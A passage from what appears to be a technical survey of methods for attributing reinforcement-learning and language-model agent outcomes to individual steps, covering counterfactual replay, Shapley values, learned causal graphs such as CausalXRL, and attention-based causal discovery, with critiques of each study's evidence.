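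| 2 | Decides | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | None | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Executes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Redrawing step 1 gives step 2 a new coin flip, so the expected outcome falls to 0.5, just as it does when step 2 itself is redrawn. Mahale proves that these two effects are equal on every run of the chain, so more re-runs can't separate them. Re-running the episode with the actual action does separate them, because the later steps are then redrawn on both sides of the comparison. Much of the problem therefore comes from comparing the re-runs with a recorded outcome.

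Shah uses a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. After that step, deciding again no longer rescues the episode. On Mahale's chain, the rule chose step 4 in all 60 simulated runs, whereas step 2 had the largest effect under the original noise in 52 of them. Mahale interprets the first result as showing where the outcome became inevitable and the second as showing which step's own action made the difference.

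Still, choosing the executing step fits poorly with Shah's refund example. The rule avoids selecting the call that issued the refund only if the agent almost always goes through with its decision. If the agent would cancel the refund one time in ten, enough re-runs would make that small effect statistically clear, and the rule would then select the call. The step it selects therefore depends partly on how many re-runs the investigator does.

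Re-running an episode with its original noise, as Mahale proposes, gives an effect of exactly zero for any step that does nothing. A step that does something can also get a zero if its effects cancel out. In about one run in ten, step 4 reverses step 2. In those runs, changing step 2 raises one half of the outcome and lowers the other half by the same amount, so its total effect is zero even though its direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25.

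The method is also hard to apply to language models, because the two runs soon contain different text and the model's next-token probabilities diverge. In one of Mahale's simulations, with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, reusing the same random number made both runs choose the same token 41% of the time, compared with 82% for the best possible scheme.

Redrawing an action also fails at any step where the agent always makes the same choice. A fully trained agent in the Active T-Maze would move left at the start every time, so redrawing that move would give an estimated effect of zero. Forcing the agent to move right instead shows that the left move is worth half the reward. Mahale recommends reporting how often redrawing changed the action, because an estimate of zero doesn't measure the step's effect if the action never changed.

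### Steps that matter only together

Changing one step at a time gives misleading totals when steps interact. Shah's program therefore also estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its contributors. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the steps in the set $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws its actions at the other steps. The program adds steps to $S$ one by one in random order, measures how much each one raises $v$, and averages these increases for each step over many orders.

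Shah tested this on an artificial model with a known answer, in which an episode fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The true Shapley values total 0.91, which corresponds to a 0.3 chance that a redrawn step goes wrong. The probability of failure is then 0.09 if the agent redraws both steps, 0.3 if one keeps its recorded action, and 1 if both do. A step raises this probability by 0.21 when it comes first in the order and by 0.70 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and roughly zero for an irrelevant one, for a total of 0.909.

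With the same numbers, adding up the effects of single re-runs overcounts. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.09. Redrawing only the later step lowers it to 0.3. The two effects, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to 1.61, although no change could remove more than 0.91.

When actions back each other up, changing one at a time understates their importance. Suppose an episode succeeds if either of two actions is right, both were right, and a redrawn action is right half the time. Redrawing one action while keeping the other has no effect on success. Redrawing both lowers the success rate from 1 to 0.75, and the Shapley method assigns each action half of that loss, or 0.125.

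Shah's test shows that the estimator's arithmetic is correct on a tiny model, but real agents raise further difficulties. One order of 10 steps needs about 10 values of $v$, so 50 orders with 20 re-runs per value would take 10,000 re-runs. The method also holds recorded actions fixed after earlier ones have changed, and those actions may no longer make sense. For example, the recorded action may be to open a particular drawer when the agent is now in another room.

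### How repeatable the estimates are in ALFWorld

Nobody knows the true effect of each step in a realistic task, but an investigator can at least check whether a second set of re-runs gives the same answer. Zhang did this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with an agent based on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. The study took four steps from each of 43 recorded episodes, 172 in all. It re-ran the episode from each step 16 times with the actual action and 16 times with each of four alternatives, then repeated everything with new random seeds. This produced two independent sets, with 27,520 re-runs in total.

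The banks agreed fairly well on the size of the effects, with a Pearson correlation of 0.736, but poorly on their order, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.330. A few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the rest are mostly noise. That probably happened here, since 105 of the 172 steps had an effect of exactly zero in older data with three re-runs per action. One extra success in 16 re-runs changes a success rate by 6 percentage points, which can reorder steps whose effects are near zero.

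More re-runs mainly improved how well the two banks agreed on the size of the effects. With one re-run per action in the first bank, the Pearson and rank correlations with the full second bank were both 0.236. Increasing this to 16 re-runs tripled the Pearson correlation but raised the rank correlation by less than 0.1. The order of steps within a single episode was more repeatable, but Zhang couldn't calculate its repeatability in 14 of the 43 episodes, because all four effects in one of the banks were the same.

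Only 1 effect in the first bank and 3 of the 172 in the second were individually distinguishable from zero. Zhang's criterion is strict, since it combines the least favourable ends of five confidence intervals. But even by the usual calculation, telling a success rate of 20% from one of 10% takes about 200 re-runs of each action. Most of these steps may have had small effects or none, and 16 re-runs are too few to tell which.

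Zhang also tested whether scores that take less compute agree with replay. Within episodes, scores from a language-model judge had a median rank correlation of 0.114 with the replay effects (95% interval 0.027 to 0.168). For scores based on the likelihood of the agent's actions, the median was 0.019, which was not distinguishable from zero. Both comparisons used the older data with three re-runs per action. Replay effects this noisy would lower the correlation even for a perfect judge, so the low figure doesn't by itself show that the judge was bad.

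In the recovery test, Zhang took 30 failed episodes and picked the step in each where the agent had been least confident. He replaced the action at that step with the alternative that did best in the first bank, then measured success in the second. The replacement succeeded 10.2% of the time and the original action 1.7%, a gain of 8.5 percentage points (adjusted interval 0.6 to 20.6). Picking the step at random and choosing the alternative in the same way gave a success rate of 6.9%, so the confidence score improved on random choice by only 3.3 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3). Using the judge's scores to pick the step gave a similar advantage of 3.5 points (interval 0.0 to 9.0).

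Much of the 8.5-point gain came from trying another action at all. Without the random control, the gain would look like evidence that low confidence identifies the steps that caused the failure. Replay couldn't rank the steps reliably, but it could help to pick a better action. At the low-confidence steps, the alternative that had done best in the first bank beat the average alternative by 5.9 points in the second (interval 0.5 to 13.4).

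The August 2026 version supported different conclusions. It had only the data with three re-runs per action, because Zhang didn't collect the two banks until September. When Zhang compared each score in those data with one shuffled copy of itself, neither the judge nor the likelihood score showed a detectable advantage. The latest version keeps that result but also compares the scores with 10,000 random reorderings, and by this test the judge's agreement with replay is weak but real. The main finding was originally about these scores, but it is now that replay's own rankings are too unstable to serve as ground truth.

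### Cost, restoration and the choice of alternatives

Zhang's two banks took 28 hours on an A100 graphics processor and generated 82 million tokens, or about 10 minutes and 480,000 tokens per step tested, with a small model and a fast simulator. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model needs 3 to 6 seconds per step, and it calls estimating the value of states this way "prohibitively expensive". It has a random policy finish the episodes instead. This takes much less computation, but it measures the value of a step to a random agent. In the Active T-Maze, a random agent ignores the cue, so the opening move to the left would seem useless or even harmful, since it leads away from the goal.

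Replay also requires an environment that the investigator can restore. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools because a real payment or email can't be taken back before the next re-run. The model may also behave differently each time. Mahale cites an experiment in which a language model, set to always choose the most probable token, answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. Changes in server load had slightly altered the calculations. Re-running an episode with nothing changed shows how much of this variation to expect.

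A step's measured effect depends on which alternatives replace the actual action. Suppose the actual action always succeeds, three of four alternatives are just as good, and the fourth ruins the episode. Zhang's formula gives an effect of 0.25. The effect would be zero if the investigator sampled only harmless alternatives, or if the agent redrew the action from a policy that never makes the ruinous choice. It would be 1 if the investigator forced only the ruinous action. All these numbers correctly describe the same step, so a ranking by replay means little unless readers know what replaced each action.

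## Causal graphs learned from recorded episodes

An investigator can fit a causal graph to recorded episodes without restoring the environment or doing the thousands of new runs that replay requires. But the investigator has to make assumptions about the recordings that replay mostly avoids.

### From a recording to a path

Researchers first choose the graph's variables, which in most systems are the action, the reward and quantities in the environment's state, such as a spacecraft's height or the number of barracks in a strategy game. Each step of each episode supplies one row of data, containing the state, the action, the next state and the reward. An arrow from one variable to another summarises all these rows, so a node usually stands for a quantity rather than a step.

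Researchers then decide which arrows to draw, often using a conditional independence test, which checks whether two variables are still related once the others are held fixed. For example, at the final turn in the T-Maze, the agent gets a reward for entering the arm that the cue indicated. Suppose an agent follows the cue in nine episodes out of ten and picks an arm at random in the tenth, so that it turns the wrong way 5% of the time. The table shows what an investigator would find when testing for an arrow from the turn to the reward.

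| Recordings | Success after turning up | Success after turning down | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some random turns, only episodes where the cue is "up" | 100% | 0% | Found |
| Some random turns, cue not recorded | 95% | 95% | Missed |
| No random turns, only episodes where the cue is "up" | 100% | Never happens | Untestable |

The turn decides the entire reward in all three cases, but the test detects this only if the recordings include both the cue and some wrong turns. Leaving out the cue also distorts the success rates, because the cue is a confounder. An agent forced to turn upward in every episode would succeed half the time, not 95%.

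Once the arrows are in place, the investigator fits an equation for each variable, using regression or a small neural network. To follow effects over time, they copy the graph for each step and join the copies, so that the variables at one step feed into those at the next. A path through this longer graph may run from an action through several states to a reward.

The investigator can measure the importance of individual steps only after learning the graph and fitting its equations. One way is to check whether a path in the graph connects a step's action to the reward. Another is to change a value at that step and calculate how much a later action or reward changes. This calculation resembles re-running the episode, but it uses the fitted equations instead of the environment, so a wrong arrow in the graph can produce a wrong answer.

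### An expert's graph in StarCraft II

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) assumed that a person would draw the causal graph, so their method did not search for its arrows. Their action influence model attaches an action to every arrow. For StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies, they used nine state variables and four actions. For instance, the number of friendly units depended on the numbers of supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trained a new unit. While the agent was learning to play, they used regression to fit the model's equations to recorded steps.

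To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards, then keeps the first and last links of the chain. In one example, a user asks why the agent didn't build barracks. The answer is that building a supply depot was more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings. But the path from building barracks leads to the same two goals. The goals in the explanation come from the graph, so they would be the same for any agent that took this action, whatever its network had computed.

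Madumal and colleagues also used the equations to predict the agent's next action. They assumed the agent would choose the action linked to the variable with the largest gap between its current and predicted values. With linear regression, this rule was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, 68.4% in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and 56.9% in BipedalWalker, a walking robot. The results don't include a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common action, so it is hard to tell how much the graph contributed.

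Their user study had 120 participants in four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips of the agent playing StarCraft II, and three of the groups could ask for explanations. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, scoring 2 points for a right answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The average scores out of 16 were:

- 10.90 with explanations from the causal graph
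- 10.20 with a more detailed version of the graph
- 8.97 with explanations that only named relevant variables
- 8.53 with no explanation

The score of 10.90 was significantly higher than the scores of 8.97 (p = 0.034) and 8.53 (p = 0.006). Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the participants without explanations had learned very little about the agent. Trust ratings did not differ significantly.

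The study is good evidence that causal explanations help people predict what an agent will do, but it doesn't show that the graph's arrows are correct. No participant saw a plausible graph with some wrong arrows, which might have helped almost as much.

### Arrows from independence tests

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, set out to do without the expert. An expert's graph had still been necessary in a follow-up by Madumal's group, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Yu and colleagues allow arrows only from the current state and action to the next state and other immediate results. If $u_i$ is one of the current variables, $u_{-i}$ is all the other current variables and $v_j$ is one of the results, their rule is

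$$u_i \to v_j \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

They draw the arrow if $u_i$ and $v_j$ are still related when everything else about the current step is fixed. Fixing the rest matters because the policy creates misleading correlations. If the agent fires its engine whenever it tilts, and firing it changes the agent's height, then tilt and later height are correlated even if tilt has no direct effect on height. Among steps with the same engine setting, the correlation disappears.

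Yu and colleagues prove that the rule finds the correct arrows under two assumptions. The first is that the results are independent of each other given the current state and action. The second is that the data are "faithful" to the graph, meaning that no dependence is hidden by a coincidence such as two effects cancelling exactly. Under these assumptions, the arrows don't depend on which policy produced the recordings, so in theory the graph describes only the environment.

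In their experiments, the agent's behaviour affected the graph anyway. For LunarLander, they recorded 150,000 steps from a trained policy with added noise. The noise mattered because a policy that always takes the same action in the same state leaves the test no variation in the action. Even so, the test found no arrows leading to the variable for whether the lander had come to rest. In Build-Marine, a small StarCraft II task that gives the agent a point for each new marine, the test found no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money. Workers collect the minerals that provide the money, so the arrow should be there. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent had not tried building enough workers to reveal the connection.

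They interpret the missing arrows to the resting variable partly as a sign that coming to rest is not important to the policy. The missing arrows don't support this claim about the agent. The arrows could equally be missing because the recordings contained too few landings of the right kind. An agent that always came to rest safely would also produce recordings in which nothing appeared to affect whether it did.

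### Attention weights as a filter on the arrows

The graph from these tests combines the effects of all actions. To find which arrows matter under a particular action, Yu and colleagues use attention. For each result $v_j$, a small network computes a query $q^j$ from the action. Each state variable has a key $k_i$, which is a learned constant and doesn't depend on the variable's value. The weight on state variable $i$ is

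$$\alpha_i^j = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q^j)}{1 + \sum_m \exp(k_m \cdot q^j)}$$

where the sum covers the state variables that have an arrow to $v_j$. The 1 in the denominator stands for the action's own share. An arrow counts under the action if its weight exceeds a threshold.

This design avoids one of the problems with attention in transformers. Each state variable has its own encoder, so a weight on "money" can't reflect information that an earlier layer copied from another variable. However, the threshold ignores the vectors that the weights multiply, so it can remove the arrow from a variable with a small weight and a long vector, even if that variable contributes more than the ones it keeps. The weights also sum to 1, so if ten state variables and the action are equally relevant, each gets about 0.09, and the same threshold would remove all ten variables' arrows.

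Yu and colleagues tested the method in a simple environment with known dependences and deliberately misleading correlations. Independence tests followed by attention identified 99.3% of the dependences correctly. Running the tests separately on the data for each action gave 97.0%, probably because each test had less data. Attention without any tests gave 90.0%. If these figures also count arrows that are correctly absent, as accuracy usually does, 90% may be a poor result, because it is easy to score well when a graph has few true arrows.

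In Build-Marine, attention without the tests led to explanations such as the claim that the number of supply depots naturally grows with time. The number does grow during a game, but only because the agent builds depots. The attention network had learned a correlation that helps prediction, and its weights didn't distinguish this from a causal effect. This is fairly direct evidence that attention weights need another check before anyone reads them as causal arrows.

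To explain an action, Yu and colleagues unroll the graph over several steps and highlight every path that leads to a reward. In one example from Build-Marine, the agent builds supply depots, later has more barracks, and after four steps has gone from 0 to 6 marines. The explanation is that the agent built the depots because this would eventually produce six marines. But the path includes the agent's later decisions to build barracks and marines, and it doesn't show how many marines there would have been after a different first action. Yu and colleagues also describe comparing the action with a simulated alternative, which comes closer to measuring the action's effect.

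They trained the Build-Marine agent on episodes simulated with the same causal model, and it learned about as well as agents trained with denser models. They argue that using one model for both training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intentions. But the policy is a separate network and the graph has no arrows into the action, so the graph can't show which variables the policy used.

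### Regression trees in CausalXRL

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) wanted a faster method that would also suit games in which a player controls many units at once. Their main example is MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game on a 16-by-16 map. Experts chose the variables, which are counts such as the number of the agent's (blue) barracks or the enemy's (red) "Heavy" units, a type of soldier. The method keeps a recorded step only if at least one variable has changed.

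For every ordered pair of variables, the algorithm does the following:

1. It fits a model $f$ that predicts the change in variable $i$ at the next recorded step from variable $j$ and the other variables. The model is a sum of many small regression trees, known as BART.
2. It puts two values of $j$ into the model, with the other variables held fixed, and takes the difference between the predictions: $\tau_{ji} = f(x_j = 1, x_{\text{rest}}) - f(x_j = 0, x_{\text{rest}})$. For a count, 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
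3. It draws an arrow from $j$ to $i$ if the middle 95% of these estimates lies entirely above or entirely below zero.

The same models give a "local" graph for a single game state, with a number on each arrow. They also take elapsed time as an input, which helps remove correlations between things that merely happen at the same stage of a game.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the local graphs predict the agent's actions by including the action as a variable and predicting it from the variables with arrows into it. They also compared how long their method takes to build a graph with how long PC and FCI take, two standard algorithms based on independence tests. PongDuel is a two-player version of Pong.

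| Environment | Variables | CausalXRL (% correct) | Decision tree (% correct) | Linear model (% correct) | CausalXRL (s) | FCI (s) | PC (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 81.3 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 12.6 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 81.5 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 23.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 86.0 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 20.9 |

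CausalXRL beat the decision tree in every environment except CartPole. But it combines the predictions of several BART models, each of which is already a sum of many trees, so it would probably beat a single tree even without a graph. The obvious control is a BART model that predicts the action from all the variables without using the graph's arrows. The test also left out steps where the local graph had no arrow into the action and therefore provided no explanation.

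CausalXRL is clearly faster than PC and FCI, which are slow because they try many different sets of variables to hold fixed. But the comparison doesn't include Yu and colleagues' method, which runs only one test for each pair of variables. Its number of tests grows with the square of the number of variables, as CausalXRL's number of models does.

The adjustment for confounders is also incomplete, because the model for variable $i$ leaves out the current value of $i$. Red can lose Heavy units only if it has some. If the blue agent builds "Ranged" units, which shoot from a distance, mainly in response to red Heavies, then more blue Ranged units will go along with greater losses of red Heavies, even if other blue units destroy them. Zhang and colleagues single out an arrow of this kind as a promising strategy. They support it by showing that a blue Ranged unit later destroyed a red Heavy, but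 one event isn't enough to tell how much of the arrow's strength is causal.

Zhang and colleagues also give the example of a loop in which blue Heavy and blue Ranged units each reduce the number of the other. They interpret it as a trade-off in what the agent builds. Both arrows disappear from the graph for whole episodes when the middle 99% of the estimates, rather than the middle 95%, must lie on one side of zero, so the evidence for them is relatively weak.

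### Eight experts and a surrogate

The user study had eight participants, each with more than seven years' experience of strategy games. They answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next in a MicroRTS game. In one condition they saw the local graph, and in the other they could look back at earlier game states and saw SHAP values, a standard measure of how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They got 8 of 8 answers right with the graph and 4 of 8 without it.

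If each expert answered one question per condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. All four differences would favour the same condition by chance one time in eight, so the result is suggestive at most, and Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. Some questions may also have favoured the graph. One question was which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavies, which experts could answer almost entirely by reading an arrow in the graph.

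The experts gave the local graphs average ratings above 4 out of 5 for helping them understand the agent. But one expert found the loop between Heavy and Ranged units contradictory until the experimenter explained it.

Zhang and colleagues describe their models as "human-interpretable causal surrogates of the trained policy's behavior". The models should match what the policy does over the recorded episodes, but they are not meant to recover its internal reasoning. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, similarly uses "surrogate" for an understandable model that imitates an opaque policy. A surrogate can predict an agent's actions from the number of enemy barracks even if the agent's network responds to something else that tends to accompany barracks.

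### A graph of the environment or of the agent

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the environment with a structural causal model and specifies separately what the agent can observe and control. The graphs of Madumal and Yu follow this pattern, since neither contains an equation for how the agent chooses. They describe dependencies in the environment, so any conclusion about the agent's reasons needs a further assumption, such as that the agent understands the environment and acts to gain reward.

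CausalXRL's graphs of MicroRTS reflect both the game's rules and the players' strategies. More blue barracks can lead to more blue Ranged units because the rules allow barracks to produce them, but the agent must also choose to do so. The arrows between red units likewise depend on the program that controls the enemy. If either player changed its strategy, some arrows could change even if the rules stayed the same.

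Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately included the policy in the graph, with arrows from all the state variables to the action. They assumed the rest of the graph was known and fitted the equations to recorded episodes. To score a variable, they worked out the noise in the recorded step, changed the variable by a small amount $\delta$, propagated the change through the equations, and divided the resulting change in the action by $\delta$. They joined copies of the graph to score variables and actions from several steps earlier in the same way. Of the systems built on state variables, this one comes closest to scoring how past steps affect the next action.

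In the card game Blackjack, earlier actions had higher influence scores the closer they were to the agent's fourth decision, while the dealer's visible card had about the same score at every step. The card stays the same throughout the game, so changing it at one step changes all the later copies. Each step's score counts the card's full influence, so the scores can't be added up or treated as shares of a total.

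The Blackjack scores measure changes in the agent's estimated return. When Wang and colleagues scored changes in the action instead, most scores were zero, because one extra point in the player's hand rarely changes the decision. They warn that the two measures can disagree. In a simulated farm, for example, pests would lower the return by reducing the harvest but would not change how much the agent waters the crop.

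Another of their examples shows how much the scores depend on the arrows the investigator supplies. A car has to stop at the end of a road, and its policy uses only the remaining distance to decide when to brake. The graph has an arrow from the distance travelled to the remaining distance, so both distances got the same peak score, 0.502. But the two distances always add up to the length of the road, and one can't tell from recordings which causes the other. If the arrow pointed the other way, the distance travelled would score zero.

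In *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied agents that play Atari games from recent screen images. They left the environment out of their causal analysis and counted an image feature as a cause if the agent's actions get worse when its policy has to do without that feature. This follows Granger causality, in which a cause is something that helps to predict a later event. A separate network learns to highlight such features. The result shows only what the agent's actions depend on. It doesn't show whether a feature affects the outcome by any other route.

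### Graphs whose nodes are steps

Researchers sometimes treat the steps in logs from teams of language-model agents as nodes in a causal graph. In *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe each step by features such as its technical difficulty and the consistency of its text. They use conditional independence tests to find the arrows between steps, then score each step by combining the estimated effects along all paths from it to the failure. Their method identified the decisive step with up to 36.2% accuracy. The best earlier method they cite reached 17.1% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed episodes in which people have marked the decisive step.

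An independence test needs many observations of the same two variables, but a particular step happens only once. Step 7 may be a web search in one episode and a line of code in another, so data from different steps or episodes have to be compared through general features. A high score may show only that steps of this kind often precede failures, not that this step caused this failure. The benchmark can't show whether it did, because it measures agreement with human judges rather than the result of changing the step.

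The part of the method that ranks whole agents has a more basic problem. Ma and colleagues argue that causation runs opposite to the flow of data, so they reverse every arrow in the log. In their own example, one agent collects data and passes an incomplete set to a second agent, which then fails to analyse it. Data and causation both run from the collector to the analyst here, so reversing the arrow makes the analyst's failure the cause of the collector's.

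*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) presents another system, CHIEF, which builds a causal graph from the log of a failed episode. It outperformed eight other methods on the Who&When benchmark. The paper warns that "hallucinated edges" in the graph may carry over into the final diagnosis, a risk that independence tests on measured quantities don't have.

### What the recordings have to contain

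A hidden confounder can add a false arrow to a causal graph or hide a real one. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill. Aggressive treatment is then correlated with bad outcomes in the records, even if it helps.

An investigator studying an artificial agent has an advantage over one studying doctors, because the policy's inputs fully determine its action, apart from random noise. If the graph includes everything the policy received, no hidden variable can affect both the action and what follows. CausalXRL doesn't meet this condition in MicroRTS. The policy receives the whole map, with the position and health of every unit, while the graph contains only counts. Zhang and colleagues assume that the counts cover everything relevant. But enemy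 troops near the base might prompt the agent to build Ranged units and also come within reach of its existing soldiers. The number of Ranged units and the enemy's losses would then rise together without one causing the other.

Agents with memory make this condition harder to meet. The systems of Madumal, Yu and Zhang all predict what happens next from the current state, but an agent in the T-Maze turns according to a cue that is no longer in its observation. The investigator could add the cue as a variable, but that requires knowing in advance that the cue matters, which the graph was supposed to reveal. Adding every past observation would remove that requirement but produce thousands of variables.

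The recordings also need enough variation, and good agents vary little. The more reliably an agent builds the right number of workers or follows the cue, the less its episodes show about what would happen if it didn't. Random noise in the actions produces small deviations, but seldom a long sequence of unusual decisions, such as building an economy with twice as many workers. Deliberately disturbing the agent is a more direct way to get such data.

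Including redundant variables can be as harmful as leaving variables out. If two variables always carry the same information, each looks irrelevant once the other is held fixed, and the rule used by Yu and colleagues would drop both arrows. This would happen with the two distances in the braking example. The data aren't faithful to any graph that includes both, so the proof doesn't apply. An investigator would have to notice the duplication and remove one of the variables.

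Choosing the variables also requires a good deal of human judgement. Yu and colleagues reduced the hundreds of variables in Build-Marine to six. Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure in which several experts propose variables independently, argue over disputed ones while watching the same clips, and then vote. This makes the list less likely to reflect one person's blind spots, but it can't guarantee that the list contains everything that affects the agent.

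### Accurate predictions from wrong arrows

Most evaluations of these graphs measure how well they predict, but a graph with wrong arrows can predict very well. In the corridor, a trained agent always collects the key on its way to the door, so being at the door perfectly predicts the reward. A graph with an arrow from location to reward, and none from the key, would fit every recorded episode. Its predictions would fail only for an agent that reached the door without the key, which never happens in the recordings.

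Stability is an even weaker test. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained a network to predict the next state in CartPole and LunarLander, and scored each state variable by how strongly the prediction responded to it. Across similar states, these scores varied 82% less than random scores, averaged over the two tasks. But a method that always gave the same wrong scores would have no variation, so beating random scores shows very little.

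They call the network a structural causal model, although it takes all the variables as inputs and no step of the method searches for causal arrows. The network also leaves out the policy. The pole's angle scored highest in CartPole, as expected from the physics, but the score measures how the simulated pole moves, not what the agent relies on. Two agents that visited the same states and took the same actions there would get identical scores even if one relied on the angle and the other on something correlated with it.

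Of the three main systems, only Yu and colleagues' was compared with a known causal graph, in a small environment built for the test. MicroRTS would allow a partial check on CausalXRL because its rules fix which buildings can produce which units. For example, red can get new Heavies only from its barracks. Yet in one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the arrow from red barracks to red Heavies appears when the middle 90% of the estimates must lie on one side of zero, but disappears at 95%, their usual setting. This may be because the method compares an average number of barracks with a larger number. If one barracks can produce all the Heavies red tries to build, a second adds none, even though red could get no new Heavies without the first.

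## Causal graphs computed from attention weights

Researchers can also build a causal graph from attention weights. Yu and colleagues used attention only to filter arrows that independence tests had already found. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, instead run independence tests on the attention weights of a trained network. They argue that each weight mixes direct and indirect influence, and that the tests can separate the two.

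### The theorem

In a linear structural causal model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. Let $X$ be the variables, $G$ the table of direct weights, $U$ the noise and $\Lambda$ a diagonal matrix that scales the noise. Then

$$X = GX + \Lambda U, \quad \text{so} \quad X = (I-G)^{-1}\Lambda U$$

The matrix $(I-G)^{-1}$ sums the effects along all directed paths, so its entries are total effects, while those of $G$ are only direct effects. The output of an attention head has the same form, $Z = AV$, where $A$ is the attention matrix and $V$ the value vectors. Rohekar and colleagues therefore match $A$ with $(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$, the values with the noise, and the outputs with the variables. If the values at different positions are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance matrix of the outputs is $AA^{\top}$.

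The theorem applies to one input sequence and the attention matrix $A$ from the network's deepest layer. According to the theorem, a sound causal-discovery algorithm that uses partial correlations calculated from $AA^{\top}$ will return a class of graphs that includes the true graph behind the sequence. A partial correlation measures how strongly two variables are related when other variables are held fixed. The algorithm returns a class rather than a single graph because different graphs can imply the same independences between variables. It marks each end of a link as an arrowhead, a tail or undetermined, and it allows for hidden common causes.

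Rohekar and colleagues call the method ABCD (attention-based causal discovery). It builds a separate graph for each sequence, with one node per position. In a graph of an agent's episode, a node could therefore represent a single step, which is hard to achieve with graphs learned from many recordings.

### Equal weights, but only one direct arrow

Suppose that the attention matrix for three steps is

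$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.375\end{pmatrix}$$

Step three gives steps one and two the same weight, so the attention map makes them look equally important. The covariance of steps one and three is 0.25, but with step two held fixed it becomes

$$0.25 - \frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5} = 0$$

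No arrow directly joins steps one and three, because the first two entries of row three in the matrix are exactly half those of row two. Step three's share of step one is therefore what it would get through step two. Since later steps can't cause earlier ones, an arrow must run from step two to step three. The link between steps one and two may be an arrow or a hidden common cause.

The method can also get a simple chain wrong, where each step depends on the one before. An obvious way for a head to store such a chain is for each step to attend only to itself and the previous step, which could make the third row (0, 0.5, 0.5). In the matching equations, a direct effect of −0.5 from step one to step three then exactly cancels the positive effect through step two, so steps one and three have zero covariance and the tests find no link between them. Because both are related to step two but not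 to each other, the algorithm infers that step two causes neither of them. Step three can't cause step two either, so the graph would show a hidden common cause of steps two and three instead of an arrow from step two to step three.

Attention heads can learn to store direct causes. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) studies sequences that share a hidden, tree-shaped causal graph. It proves that training a simplified two-layer transformer on them makes the first attention layer converge to the table of the graph's direct arrows. The raw weights in that layer already give the right graph, but ABCD would examine the last layer and interpret its weights as total effects.

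### What has to be true

The theorem and its derivation depend on several assumptions:

- A structural causal model generated each sequence. Different sequences may have different graphs.
- The equations are linear, with independent, normally distributed noise. Partial correlation can miss other kinds of dependence, such as a door that opens only when the agent has both a key and a code.
- Each output vector in the deepest layer identifies the input at its own position. Training a network to fill in masked words encourages this, but an agent trained only to choose actions may discard much of its input.
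- The value vectors at different positions are uncorrelated and vary equally.
- The deepest layer's attention contains the causal structure, and earlier layers only supply context through the values.
- Once a variable's direct causes are known, nothing else except its own effects gives further information about it (the causal Markov condition).
- No dependence is hidden by exact cancellation (faithfulness). The matrix with (0, 0.5, 0.5) in its third row breaks this condition.
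- The independence tests give correct answers. Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that a network's prediction errors can distort the correlations and that one wrong test can cause further errors in the graph.

The assumption about values is especially doubtful. Rohekar and colleagues justify it by the central limit theorem and by treating the columns of the value matrix as independent projections of the input vectors. But if the projections are random and independent, the covariance between two positions' values is proportional to the dot product of their input vectors, so it is zero only if those vectors are at right angles. In a deep network, earlier layers copy information between positions, which tends to make the vectors more alike.

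Leaving out the values also makes attention sinks look like causes. Suppose steps two and three each put 90% of their attention on step one and 10% on themselves. The correlation between them is then 0.99 and vanishes when step one is held fixed, so the graph shows step one as the cause of both. The graph would be the same if step one's value vector were zero, so that the head passed on nothing from it.

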